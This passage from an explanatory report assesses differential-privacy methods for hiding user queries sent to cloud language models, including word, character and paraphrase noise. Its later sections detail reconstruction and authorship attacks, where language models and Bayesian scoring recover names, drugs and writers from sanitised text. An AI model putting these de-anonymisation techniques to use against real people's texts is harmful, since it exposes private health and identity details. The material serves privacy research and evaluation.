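The system splits a query into an instruction, such as "continue this article", and a document. It sends the instruction unaltered and uses a method called RANTEXT to replace the document's tokens. For each token, RANTEXT adds random noise to the token's embedding and measures how far the noisy point is from the original. Every token within that distance of the original becomes a candidate replacement. The exponential mechanism then picks one, favouring those closer to the original. RANTEXT deletes any token outside a vocabulary of 11,000 common English tokens, which removes many names.

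In one example, the document is about a man who has waited 19 years for a visa. The cloud model receives a garbled version and writes about a woman who hopes for a new life in the United States and faces a lot of bureaucracy. The local model reads this text and the original opening, keeps the parts that fit, and writes about the man.

Tong and colleagues gave the system the first 50 tokens of an article and asked for the next 100. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. The local model was a compressed, 3.9-gigabyte Vicuna 7B, and the cloud model was GPT-4. For the medical texts, they used Llama 3.1 8B locally and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the cloud.

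| Text | Cloud model alone | Local model alone | InferDPT with RANTEXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, ε = 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, ε = 3 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Research papers, ε = 3 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Medical questions, ε = 2 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Financial news, ε = 2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Tong and colleagues describe the system's quality as comparable to GPT-4's. That is roughly true for news, but the system barely improves on the local model for research papers and financial news.

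The news score also depends surprisingly little on the noise: it is 0.54 at ε = 1 and 0.64 at ε = 10. At ε = 2, only 1.3% of the replacements were synonyms of the original token, so little of the document's meaning can have reached GPT-4. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving a weak local model well-written prose to imitate, whatever its subject. Giving the local model an unrelated GPT-4 article would test this.

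InferDPT also scored higher on coherence than GPT-4 did with the unaltered document (0.74 against 0.63 for news). Carpentier and colleagues say such results don't make sense and that they couldn't check them without access to the code. The results may still be correct, because coherence here means the similarity between the opening and the continuation, so a model that keeps repeating the opening can score higher than one that moves the story on.

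Neither measure shows whether an answer is correct. Ruiz's question has a right answer, unlike the continuation of a news article. If "isoniazid" is replaced with "ethambutol" in the question, the cloud model's reply will contain advice about ethambutol. The local model could detect the problem only if it contained enough information about isoniazid, in which case it might not need the cloud model.

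### A candidate list built around the secret

RANTEXT's proof covers less than the name LDP suggests. It shows that any two tokens on the list built around a real token t would give each output with probabilities within a factor of e^ε. The proof uses t's list for both tokens, but the program would build a different list for a different token, centred on that token.

An LDP guarantee applies to everything the program does with each input, including how it builds the list. Suppose that each word is a single token and that the list around "isoniazid" never has more than 500 tokens. The original token always has the highest score, so the program sends "isoniazid" unchanged at least once in 500 runs on average. Suppose also that the list around "lasagne" includes "isoniazid" only once in a million runs. The program is then at least 2,000 times as likely to send "isoniazid" when the input is "isoniazid"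 as when it is "lasagne", but LDP at ε = 1 allows a factor of at most about 2.7.

Tong and colleagues prove that any token can appear on any other token's list, so the provider can never rule out a word, but their proof doesn't limit how unlikely a word can become. RANTEXT may still hide words well in practice, and its lists are usually longer than CusText's, but the stated ε doesn't bound what the provider learns about the user's word.

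### From one word to a whole query

Each of these budgets covers one word. By composition, replacing n words with budget ε each uses a total of nε. Meisenbacher and colleagues calculated this total for three collections of real writing. The last column below shows how far the provider's odds can rise under that total.

| Text | Words | Total ε at 1 per word | Allowed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz's query | 30 | 30 | about 10^13 |
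| Average work email | 77 | 77 | about 10^33 |
| Average Yelp review | 209 | 208 | about 10^90 |
| Average post on a mental health forum | 305 | 304 | about 10^132 |

With a factor of 10^13, a suspicion of one in a trillion could rise to about 91%. The factor for a review is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the guarantee for the whole text puts no meaningful limit on how much a suspicion could rise. The guarantee can be even weaker for metric methods, because the exponent is also multiplied by the distances between words.

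Tong and colleagues argue that InferDPT avoids this problem because it perturbs each token only once, so the budget for each token remains ε. This is correct for a secret that affects a single word. If the provider already knew the other 29 words of Ruiz's query and they were unrelated to the drug, only the budget for "isoniazid" would count. But Ruiz's liver problem also shows in "liver", "enzymes" and "tripled", so the budgets for these words add up. Budgets also add up across several turns about the same illness.

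The large ε totals are upper limits on what a provider can learn, and a real provider will usually learn less. Experiments are needed to measure how much attackers recover from a method with a total ε of 208, just as they are for a PII filter.

The total for Ruiz's 30 words could in principle stay within the limit of 2.4, but that would leave only 0.08 for each word. With CusText's groups of 20, the program would keep each word at most 5.2% of the time, compared with 5% if it chose uniformly at random. The cloud model would receive a nearly random word from each of the 30 groups, and the groups would still be visible.

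Meisenbacher and colleagues give every text in a collection the same total privacy budget and divide it by the number of words in the text. With a total of 208, a 50-word review gets 4.2 per word and an 800-word review gets 0.26. Short texts therefore come out almost readable, while long ones are badly garbled.

### Length and grammar

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) object in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* that replacing words one by one can't satisfy LDP for whole texts at any ε, because the output always has as many words as the input. A 30-word query can never produce a 31-word output, so anyone who receives 31 words can rule out that query with certainty. Feyisetan and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by comparing only texts of equal length.

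They also argue that the metric hides how fast the budget grows. The distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between words in the same position. If one person writes "today" at the start of a sentence and another puts it at the end, the remaining words shift by one place, and each is compared with its neighbour. The distance therefore grows with the length of the sentence, even though the difference in style is the same. A larger distance allows a larger factor, even though ε hasn't changed.

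The method also damages grammar, because it picks each replacement independently of the rest of the sentence. Mattern and colleagues ran Feyisetan and colleagues' program on 1,000 random words and counted how often it changed the part of speech, for example from a noun to an adjective. It changed 17.3% of words this way at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. Both values of ε gave little privacy in their tests. The method also keeps the words in the same order, so a writer's habit of using long sentences full of subordinate clauses remains visible after the noise and can help to identify the author.

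Later methods have dealt with the grammar better than with the length. SanText+ and CusText+ keep common words, which leaves much of the sentence structure intact. In Ruiz's query, CusText+ would send "Should I" and "it" as typed. Chen and colleagues concede that these words can help an attacker guess the others. They also note that some words need more protection than others. *A Different Level Text Protection Mechanism With Differential Privacy* (2024) extends CusText by varying the noise with each word's importance. But if a program determines importance from the private text, the choice of noise level can itself reveal something about that text.

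A language model can also repair the noisy text. When Meisenbacher and colleagues had GPT-4o mini clean up reviews that SanText had altered at the strictest setting, average perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, fell from 1,009 to 50. The cleanup is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget, but it can't restore facts that the noise has removed.

### Predicting whether a noisy query is worth sending

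Users can't easily tell from ε how much of a text will survive. Carpentier and colleagues show this with an invented record for Emily Carter. At ε = 100, their program changed her first name to Rachel and moved her birthday by one day, but kept her street address, 482 Maple Street. At ε = 35, the output was an unusable string of unrelated word fragments, some of them unprintable, even though an ε of 35 would give almost no privacy under ordinary differential privacy.

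The same value of ε can also damage some texts much more than others. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B summarised news articles after noise was added to them, and each summary was scored by its similarity to the original article. At ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth scored above 0.62. Without noise, the average score was 0.86.

One proposed gatekeeper estimates how well the cloud model would do with the noisy text before sending anything. A small model on the device does the task twice, once with the original text and once with the noisy text. The gatekeeper then combines three similarity scores with ε to produce the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the gatekeeper sends nothing, and the user gets the small model's answer to the original query.

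In the paper's most favourable test, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate articles into French, a prediction from ε alone was off by more than 0.1 for 61% of texts. With Llama 3.2 1B as the local model, this fell to 24%. Overly optimistic predictions, which waste money on useless queries, fell from 25% to 13%. The paper's headline figures are better, at 8% and 5%, but for those the local model corrected the noisy text before the cloud model translated it, so part of the improvement may come from the corrected text being easier to predict.

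The check reduces privacy because the decision to send depends on the original text. In an extreme case, a user types one word and the gatekeeper sends the noisy version only if it is close enough in meaning. A provider that knows the rule can guess that the word it receives is probably the real one. Carpentier and colleagues accept that this weakens the formal guarantee but expect it to matter little for long texts. They also warn against retrying with fresh noise until the result looks good, because a provider that receives several versions can average them.

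The gatekeeper would also probably approve a version of Ruiz's query in which "tripled" had become "doubled", because the score measures only overall similarity.

### Hiding the real query among decoys

In *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the user's device marks the sensitive details in a query and suggests alternatives for each. The provider receives the unaltered query mixed with versions that contain the alternatives, and answers all of them, so the answer to the real query is as good as if the user had sent it alone. Mai and colleagues report over 20% higher utility than earlier methods that add noise to each query.

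The drawback is the cost of the extra answers, so the proposed solution spreads this cost across users. A third company, the noise sampler, groups queries from many users who want the same kind of thing, such as restaurant tips for different countries, and sends them in one mixed batch. This cuts the cost by up to a factor of five compared with sending each user's decoys separately. The user's device encrypts the sensitive details so that only the provider can read them, and the sampler hides which user sent which query.

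For Ruiz, the batch might cover when to stop each of 20 drugs after a rise in liver enzymes. This is close to requesting thresholds for a fixed list of drugs, except that Ruiz wouldn't need to write the whole list and other users would share the bill. It would work only if enough people asked the same question at about the same time, which is more likely for questions about restaurants than for questions about isoniazid.

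The guarantee is also narrower than LDP's. It applies only among the listed alternatives for details that the device has marked. Both the sampler and the provider can read the rest of the question. Users also have to trust these two companies not to work together, in addition to trusting the program on the device.

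## Randomising characters and paraphrasing with private sampling

Replacing "isoniazid" with "ethambutol" gives the cloud model a correctly spelled query about the wrong drug, with no sign that anything changed. Batan Arachchige and colleagues instead use a gatekeeper that swaps characters at random, and the cloud model repairs what it can before doing the task. The researchers expect it to repair ordinary words, which are common in its training data, but not names, phone numbers or record numbers.

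### How the character method works

The program handles each character of the query separately and recognises 94 of them: the letters, digits and punctuation marks on a US keyboard. It sends a character unchanged with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 93)

and otherwise sends one of the other 93, each with equal probability. This is randomised response with 94 options, so each character has ordinary LDP with budget ε.

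At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so a character stays unchanged with probability 148/241, or 0.615. In a six-letter word, an average of 3.7 letters stay unchanged, and the probability that all six do is 0.615⁶, or 5.4%. By composition, the word has a privacy budget of 30, which allows the provider's odds to rise by a factor of about 10^13. Ruiz's query has 124 characters without the spaces, so its total budget is 620. The support for the method comes from experiments.

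The program leaves spaces unchanged, so the provider also sees the number of words and the length of each. Mattern and colleagues' objection that replacing words leaves the length of a text visible applies here too.

### Tests on medical records and emails

The researchers tested the method on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They treated names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers as sensitive, and everything else as ordinary. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B then restored the noisy texts and summarised them. The table gives GPT-4o mini's results on the medical records, alongside the chance that six random characters all stay unchanged.

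| ε per character | Six random characters survive | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 14% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 29% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7 | 61% | 92.5% | 74.1% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend ε = 5.5 for GPT-4o mini and 6 for Llama. At ε = 5.5, summaries of the restored records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals.

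They also calculated how often random strings as long as the sensitive words would survive unchanged, and found that the models restored sensitive words at close to this rate. They conclude that recovery is no better than random guessing. But an attacker gets the same rate by copying each noisy word without trying to repair it, so the result shows only that two models did little better than copying. A more determined attacker might do better.

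The test also counts a name as protected if the model restores it with a small spelling error, such as "Stephenson" for "Stevenson", although someone reading the log could easily find the right person.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini try to improve its first attempt. At ε = 5.5, the second attempt raised the restoration rate by 1.5 percentage points for sensitive words and by only 0.7 for ordinary words. The researchers found it reassuring that 98.7% of the newly restored words were ordinary, but most words in a medical record are ordinary, so this is weak evidence that the sensitive ones were protected.

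### Comparison with Presidio and word replacement

In another test, the researchers compared the method with Presidio and with Feyisetan and colleagues' word replacement. They compared results rather than privacy budgets, because a budget per character means something different from a budget per word, and Presidio has no budget. They measured privacy by the share of sensitive words the cloud model failed to restore, and usefulness by the similarity of the summaries. They gave the model the same instruction to repair and summarise the text in every case.

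At similar levels of privacy, character noise preserved the summaries better than word replacement did. This is plausible because a model can detect a misspelt word more easily than a correctly spelled word that is wrong. Presidio's summaries were also very close to the originals, but Presidio offers only one setting, whereas a user can raise or lower ε.

Character noise has an advantage for identifiers that a filter doesn't recognise. Presidio might miss "MRN 00-34-81-92" (a medical record number) or "j.holmes ext 74219" and let it through unchanged, whereas the noise scrambles every string. Suppose an attacker knows that a ten-character string is a phone number and guesses a digit wherever another kind of character has replaced one. At ε = 5.5, the attacker gets the whole number right only about 6% of the time.

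The noise affects numbers in a question the same way. If Ruiz typed a liver-enzyme result of 187, all three digits would arrive intact 38% of the time, and the surrounding words would seldom help the model guess a lost digit. Presidio is safer for the names it detects, because it sends none of their letters.

### Searching a list of names

The method depends on sensitive words being hard to guess from a few letters. Random record numbers are, but names come from known lists. At ε = 5, each letter in the noisy word that matches one name but not another multiplies the odds in favour of the first name by 148.

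Batan Arachchige and colleagues give the example of a patient named Chervy, whose name becomes "Ch%r$y". They consider Cherry, Charly and Sherry all plausible readings. Cherry and Charly match the noisy word in four places, as Chervy does. Sherry matches in only three, so at ε = 5 the noise alone makes it 148 times less likely than the others. A model would probably guess Cherry and be wrong, but an attacker with the clinic's patient list might find that Chervy is the only name on it that fits.

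To estimate how well such a search would work, suppose the attacker has a list of 1,000 equally likely six-letter surnames, and any two have a 10% chance of sharing the letter in a given position. At least four letters survive 57% of the time, and then usually no other name fits as well. Choosing the name with the most matching letters would be right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5.4% for copying the noisy word. With 10,000 names, it would still be right about 40% of the time.

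Ruiz would be even easier to find. The noise leaves the first name four characters long and the surname, with its comma, five. Few names on a list of Vermont vets would have those lengths, and one or two unchanged letters would often be enough to choose among them.

The researchers accept that a patient list or staff directory would make guessing easier, but they treat this as a linkage attack outside their threat model. This is a large exception, because protection against side knowledge is a main reason to prefer LDP to a filter. With a privacy budget of 30 for a six-letter name, the formal guarantee still holds but is too weak to prevent such guessing.

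Their own results also suggest that lists matter. The models restored cities and states more often than street names, which the researchers attribute to the smaller and more familiar set of possible answers. They found no consistent relationship between a word's frequency and how often the models restored it. They now think context matters more, because it leaves few candidates for an ordinary word and many for a name. A list of names also reduces the number of candidates.

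Even if the name stayed hidden, the method would do little to hide quasi-identifiers. "Only", "vet", "town" and "Vermont" are ordinary words, which the cloud model is meant to restore. The model, and therefore the provider, would probably also recover "isoniazid", since on average six or seven of its nine letters survive at ε = 5.5 and few other drug names would fit.

### What stronger models might recover

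GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024, were small models even then. Batan Arachchige and colleagues advise users to choose ε by testing against a strong model, because a weaker one is unlikely to restore more, but didn't run such a test.

Related experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled the letters within words and asked several models to restore the sentences. Even with every word fully scrambled, GPT-4 reduced the number of edits needed to reach the original by 95%. Most of the other models struggled at that level.

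In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every character of school mathematics problems. With one inserted each time, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while the smaller Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. Llama models could hardly handle the text. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the noisy problems. This rose to 66.0% when it was told to remove the noise first and to 78.8% when given one worked example.

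Both experiments kept all the original letters, which made the task easier than restoring text with more than a quarter of its letters gone. Neither tested whether a model could recover names. They are still a good reason to treat the 18% as a minimum, although they don't show how much a 2026 model would restore from Batan Arachchige and colleagues' texts.

### Paraphrasing with a noisy sampler

A gatekeeper can also have a language model on the device rewrite the whole query and add the randomness as it writes. Utpala, Hooker and Chen designed one version, DP-Prompt, to hide who wrote a text, since paraphrasing removes many of a writer's stylistic habits (*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, 2023).

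A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. DP-Prompt then does the following:

1. It clips the scores to a fixed range, so that anything below b₁ becomes b₁ and anything above b₂ becomes b₂.
2. It divides the scores by a number T, called the temperature.
3. It picks a token at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T).
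4. It adds the token to the paraphrase and repeats the process, up to n tokens.

At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a high one it often picks poor ones. Apart from the clipping, this is how chatbots normally choose their words. It is also an exponential mechanism, with the model's score as the measure of quality. Changing the query can change a clipped score by at most b₂ − b₁, so each token has a budget of 2(b₂ − b₁)/T, and the whole paraphrase has

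ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T

The formula uses the number of tokens in the paraphrase and ignores the length of the original. A long query and a short one can produce the same paraphrase, so the original's length is not visible. However, the program must sample from the whole vocabulary. If it drops unlikely tokens, as many systems do to improve the text, some outputs become impossible for some queries and the guarantee fails.

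The budget depends on the range of scores. In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) measured the scores of FLAN-T5-base, a small open model from Google, and set the limits at −19.23 and 7.48. This range is 26.71 wide, so at T = 1 each token uses a budget of 53.4 and a 100-token paraphrase uses 5,342. That allows the provider's odds to rise by a factor of about 10^2320. With the clipping limits that Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) chose for Llama 3.1 8B in *DP-GTR*, each token uses 19.4, and 100 tokens still use 1,940.

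Keeping the total within Ruiz's limit of 2.4 would require a temperature of about 2,200 with FLAN-T5-base. The best token would then be only about 1.2% more likely than the worst at every step, and the paraphrase would be a random string of tokens.

Some papers report much smaller budgets for the same method. In *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025) clipped the scores of FLAN-T5-large between −95 and 8. The formula gives ε = 206 per token for this range at T = 1, but they count the range as 1 after rescaling and so report ε = 2. The lower figure can't describe the text they produced. If the scores lay between 0 and 1, the best token would be at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst. With about 32,000 tokens to choose from, the model would pick the best one less than 0.01% of the time and write gibberish. But a classifier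 trained on the actual rewrites could still sort BBC news articles by topic with an F1 of 88%.

### What the paraphrases hide

Utpala and colleagues tested DP-Prompt on film and business reviews, each set written by ten people. They measured usefulness by how well a classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones, and privacy by how well another could identify the author. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the reviews at T = 1.5, the sentiment classifier did as well as it had on the originals. For film reviews, the F1 score for identifying the author fell from 0.99 to about 0.45 when the attacker had trained only on original reviews, but only to about 0.89 when the attacker had trained on paraphrases, which a provider could easily produce with the same program.

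These results come from a setup that can't protect a query, because the user has to send the original text to OpenAI for paraphrasing. Utpala and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of LDP and ran further tests with six open models of up to seven billion parameters. None of them preserved the reviews' sentiment as well as GPT-3.5, even with much less noise. With a three-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, raising the temperature from 0.75 to 1.75 cut author identification from 0.26 to 0.05 in one test. It also cut the sentiment score from 0.74 to 0.38, which is worse than random guessing between two classes.

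Paraphrasing can hide an author's style without hiding the facts. In one example from Utpala and colleagues, GPT-3.5 thoroughly reworded a restaurant review but kept the $8 cocktail, the $3.25 club soda and the lack of phone reception. They warn that postcodes, bank details and gender can survive a paraphrase. A good paraphrase of Ruiz's query would still mention the only vet in a small Vermont town.

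### Meaning, quality and style

Meisenbacher and Matthes measured how paraphrases by FLAN-T5-base change with the privacy budget. They trained an attacker on paraphrased blog posts to identify which of ten bloggers wrote each post.

| ε per token | ε for 100 tokens | Similarity to original | Perplexity (lower is more natural) | Author identification (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | – | 1.00 | 41 | 66% |
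| 250 | 25,000 | 0.83 | 905 | 57% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 928 | 53% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.60 | 1,234 | 34% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 0.59 | 8,770 | 3% |

At an epsilon of 25 per token, the attack failed almost completely, even though a total epsilon of 2,500 provides no useful formal guarantee. But the text was also close to unreadable, which the similarity score of 0.59 hardly reflects. At 100 per token and above, the noise protected authors less well than sampling from the three highest-scoring tokens, a method that has no formal guarantee and kept slightly less of the meaning, with a similarity of 0.79.

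*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) shows both extremes with a short review whose writer pleads for their name and email address to stay private. At ε = 1,000 per token, DP-Prompt returned the review almost word for word, with the capitals removed. At ε = 10 it returned a string of unrelated words and fragments. Other rewriting methods gave very different results at the same two values, partly because some count the privacy budget per token and others per sentence.

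Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes compared DP-Prompt with a noise-free method that removes one sentence at a time and has a model invent a replacement from the surrounding text. On the BBC articles, topic classification reached 98% with the noise-free method, against 88% with DP-Prompt at T = 1 and 29% at T = 1.5. They describe the output of noisy methods as often nonsensical, repetitive or too short. But the noise gave better protection. An attacker trained on rewritten Yelp reviews identified the author with an F1 of 67% after the noise-free method and 19% after DP-Prompt at T = 1. The noise-free method would not help Ruiz anyway, because the invented sentences might concern another drug.

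Li, Fan and colleagues used DP-Prompt to paraphrase 200 common-sense questions, each with five possible answers, and 200 questions about documents, then sent the paraphrases to GPT-3.5. When FLAN-T5-base did the paraphrasing, they judged the answers to the document questions too poor to be useful. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 paraphrased better, but the settings that gave good answers also kept much of the original wording. Small gains in accuracy came with large losses of privacy, which makes the temperature hard to choose.

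Their own system, DP-GTR, makes ten noisy paraphrases and finds the words that recur, which in Ruiz's query would very likely include "isoniazid". It then tells a model to write a new version based on the most fluent paraphrase that avoids those words. Averaged over a range of temperatures with GPT-3.5, this reduced the word overlap with the original common-sense questions from 50% to 30%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. The ten paraphrases also use ten times the privacy budget of one.

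Noisy rewriting also changes the tone of a text. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) examined 9,691 web documents after rewriting them with two methods that sample tokens in the same way as DP-Prompt. Both methods made the text more impersonal. Personal pronouns, direct questions, and words for time and place became rarer. One method didn't recover the original style even at large privacy budgets. Arnold attributes this to the texts its model had learned to paraphrase from.

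Removing direct questions and personal pronouns may make a writer harder to recognise, but it can also remove the question the user wants answered, such as "Should I stop taking it?" If the paraphrase only reports a rise in liver enzymes during isoniazid treatment, the model might reply with a general description of the drug's side effects.

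## Recovering the original text from a perturbed query

A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover the original words from perturbed text. The simplest version replaces each noisy word with the word closest to it in meaning. Many gatekeepers can leave a word unchanged, so the noisy word is itself a candidate and often the closest one, in which case the attacker copies it. An attacker who knows how the gatekeeper selects replacements can do better.

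### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Suppose Ruiz's gatekeeper replaces the drug name with one from a group of four at ε = 3, and the provider receives "ethambutol". By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ruiz typed a given drug is proportional to the product of three numbers: the chance that the gatekeeper outputs "ethambutol" when given that drug, the share of queries that mention the drug, and how well the drug fits the rest of the query.

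The provider can calculate the first number from the published method. It can estimate the second by counting words in similar text, and the third with a language model. With invented distances, frequencies and fits, the calculation looks like this:

| Drug Ruiz might have typed | Chance of becoming "ethambutol" | Share of queries | Belief without context | Fit with the other words | Belief with context |
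|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethambutol | 44% | 2% | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| paracetamol | 15% | 90% | 84% | 1 | 17% |
| rifampicin | 23% | 3% | 4% | 20 | 17% |
| isoniazid | 20% | 5% | 6% | 50 | 61% |

An attacker who picks the word nearest to the perturbed one guesses ethambutol. If the attacker also considers frequency, the guess becomes paracetamol, because far more people ask about it. But the query also mentions a drug started last month and a rise in liver enzymes, which fit isoniazid much better, so the attacker's final guess is isoniazid, which is correct. A real provider would see noisy versions of those other words too, which would make the fit harder to judge.

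### Recovering half of the replaced words

Tong, Chen and colleagues, some of whom also built InferDPT, turned this rule into two attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024). The context-free attack uses only the replacement probabilities and the word frequencies. The contextual attack takes the ten best candidates from the context-free attack and also scores how well each fits the surrounding noisy words. To produce this score, the team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell correct guesses from wrong ones.

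The attacker needs to know the gatekeeper's method and its ε, and to have a sample of text similar to the private text. The team used 1,000 sentences from the same collection as the 20,000 private sentences, with no overlap. They ran the gatekeeper's program on the sample 100 times and trained BERT on the resulting noisy sentences, whose originals they knew. A cloud provider with old query logs has far more text than this.

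Words missing from the sample would have a frequency of zero, so the attacker would never guess them. The team therefore added a small constant to every frequency. Without the constant, the context-free attack's success rate against SanText+ on film reviews at ε = 2 fell from 18% to 13%.

The contextual attack recovered 50.3% of the words that CusText+ treats as sensitive, at ε = 4 and again on film reviews. At this ε, with groups of 20 words, CusText's formula leaves a word unchanged at most 28% of the time, so copying the noisy text would recover far fewer words. The team reports a relative improvement of 46.4% over the best earlier attack, which implies that that attack recovered about 34%.

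Most of the attack's success came from probabilities and frequencies. It still recovered 47.0% when it considered only the top candidate, so that context couldn't change the answer. Context may have added so little because the reviews are short and the neighbouring words were noisy too.

The attacks also require few resources. On one graphics card, the context-free attack processed 1,000 words in less than five minutes, and the contextual attack took less than 25 minutes. With a sample of only 200 sentences, the contextual attack still recovered 47.3%.

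The attack is much less useful when the sample is poorly matched to the queries. When the team used film reviews as the sample to attack a set of factual questions and paragraphs at ε = 3, their attacks did only about as well as the older ones. A provider with logs of similar queries is therefore better placed to recover the original text than a thief who has only a few noisy queries and doesn't know what people usually ask.

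CusText+ replaces many ordinary nouns and adjectives as well as names, so the 50.3% does not measure how often names are recovered. The team separately tested its attack on personal names in Yelp reviews, and it again did better than the older attacks.

Similar attacks can work on text that a model has reworded. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) applies both attacks to a local model's rewrites, after matching the words in the original to those in the rewrite.

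### Asking a language model to undo the noise

Instead of doing the calculation, an attacker can ask a language model to restore the text. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this attack in two settings. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send the model instructions, which include a sample pair of original and noisy text. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and trains it further on thousands of such pairs.

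For the black-box test, the team used Feyisetan and colleagues' word-replacement program to alter 284 short Wikipedia passages about events. They then looked for identifiers that the noise had removed and the model had put back. Identifiers included dates, numbers and organisations as well as names.

The main reported success rate is the share of passages in which the model recovered at least one removed identifier. The figure in brackets below is the average share of removed identifiers that the model recovered, which better indicates how much of the text the model recovers.

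| Model | ε = 4 per word | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% (1%) | 77% (27%) | 94% (56%) |
| GPT-4o | 6% (1%) | 65% (17%) | 91% (47%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% (1%) | 60% (12%) | 82% (32%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% (0.4%) | 38% (7%) | 63% (18%) |

At ε = 4 the attack nearly always failed, but Pang and colleagues note that small budgets also leave the text of little use.

The models probably did well partly because they had learned the facts in training. The team assumed that the passages were in the models' training data. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the noise had changed "Copenhagen" to "lewisham". Claude 3 Opus restored Copenhagen but also named the show's presenters, who weren't in the original passage, so it was evidently drawing on its training data. No model could have learned Ruiz's test results in training, so the black-box figures may greatly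 overstate what an attacker would recover from a private query.

The white-box experiments include a fairer test, on passages the models had not seen. At ε = 12, the open model OPT-6.7B recovered at least one identifier in 64% of these passages and 18% of the removed identifiers overall. The results were almost the same on Wikipedia text from its training data, at 64% and 19%, so this model didn't need to have seen a passage to recover identifiers from it. On Enron emails, it reached 58% and 17%. The team didn't test the stronger commercial models on unseen text, so it is unclear how much of Claude's 56% came from memorized text.

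The attack had a lower success rate against DP-Prompt, the noisy paraphrasing method, but this isn't a sign of better privacy, because the paraphrases had kept most of the identifiers and there were fewer to recover. Claude 3 Opus recovered a missing identifier in about a third of passages paraphrased by GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5.

### Naming the author of a noisy review

An attacker may be able to identify a writer without recovering the original words. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested this with four word-replacement methods: SanText+, Feyisetan and colleagues' method, Mahalanobis and 1-Diffractor. Mahalanobis changes the shape of the noise to suit words with few close neighbours. 1-Diffractor arranges the vocabulary along a line and moves each word a random distance along it.

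They criticised Tong and colleagues for giving long texts a larger total privacy budget than short ones. They based their own total on the average text length, so ε = 1 per word gives every Yelp review a total budget of 208, regardless of its length.

The Yelp test used 17,295 reviews by ten people. A classifier trained on 90% of the reviews predicted who wrote the rest. One attacker trained it on the original reviews, while a stronger attacker first ran the training reviews through the same noise program. Without noise, the classifier was right 95% of the time.

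| Method and ε per word | Similarity to original | Attacker trained on originals | Attacker trained on noisy text | Attacker trained on text rewritten by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanText+, 1 | 0.42 | 43.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| SanText+, 3 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Feyisetan and colleagues, 1 | 0.17 | 20.2% | 73.5% | 25.6% |
| Feyisetan and colleagues, 20 | 0.71 | 55.9% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
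| 1-Diffractor, 0.1 | 0.51 | 46.9% | 88.4% | 80.8% |
| 1-Diffractor, 2 | 0.93 | 81.6% | 93.9% | 89.2% |

The last column gives results for noisy reviews that GPT-4o mini rewrote before the attacker received them. At the middle setting of SanText+, the attacker trained on noisy text reached 86.2%.

The most striking result is for Feyisetan and colleagues' method at ε = 1, where the noise removed nearly all of the reviews' meaning. An attacker trained on the original reviews did little better than always guessing the most prolific reviewer, who wrote 17% of the reviews, but an attacker trained on noisy text identified the right reviewer 73.5% of the time. Length and punctuation probably explain much of this. Word replacement leaves both largely unchanged, so someone who writes 400-word reviews full of dashes would still be identifiable.

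The noise removed the content of the reviews more effectively than the author's identity. After SanText+, a classifier distinguished positive reviews from negative ones no better than always answering "positive" would. However, most of the reviews are positive and the classifier did only slightly better on the originals, so this test could show only a small difference.

These reviewers were unusually easy to identify because each had written more than 1,300 reviews. Among 28 senders of Enron emails, the classifier named the right person 38% of the time without noise, and 17% to 20% of the time on text perturbed with SanText+ after training on noisy text. For posts by 50 people on a mental health forum, it was right only 24% of the time even without noise, and after training on noisy posts it appeared to name the same person every time. The forum results therefore can't show whether noise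 protects the people who most need it.

A recognisable writing style, like a name in the text, matters mainly when whoever reads the query lacks the customer records. It also matters if someone uses a second account to keep a health problem separate from their work.

### Rewriting as an attack and as a defence

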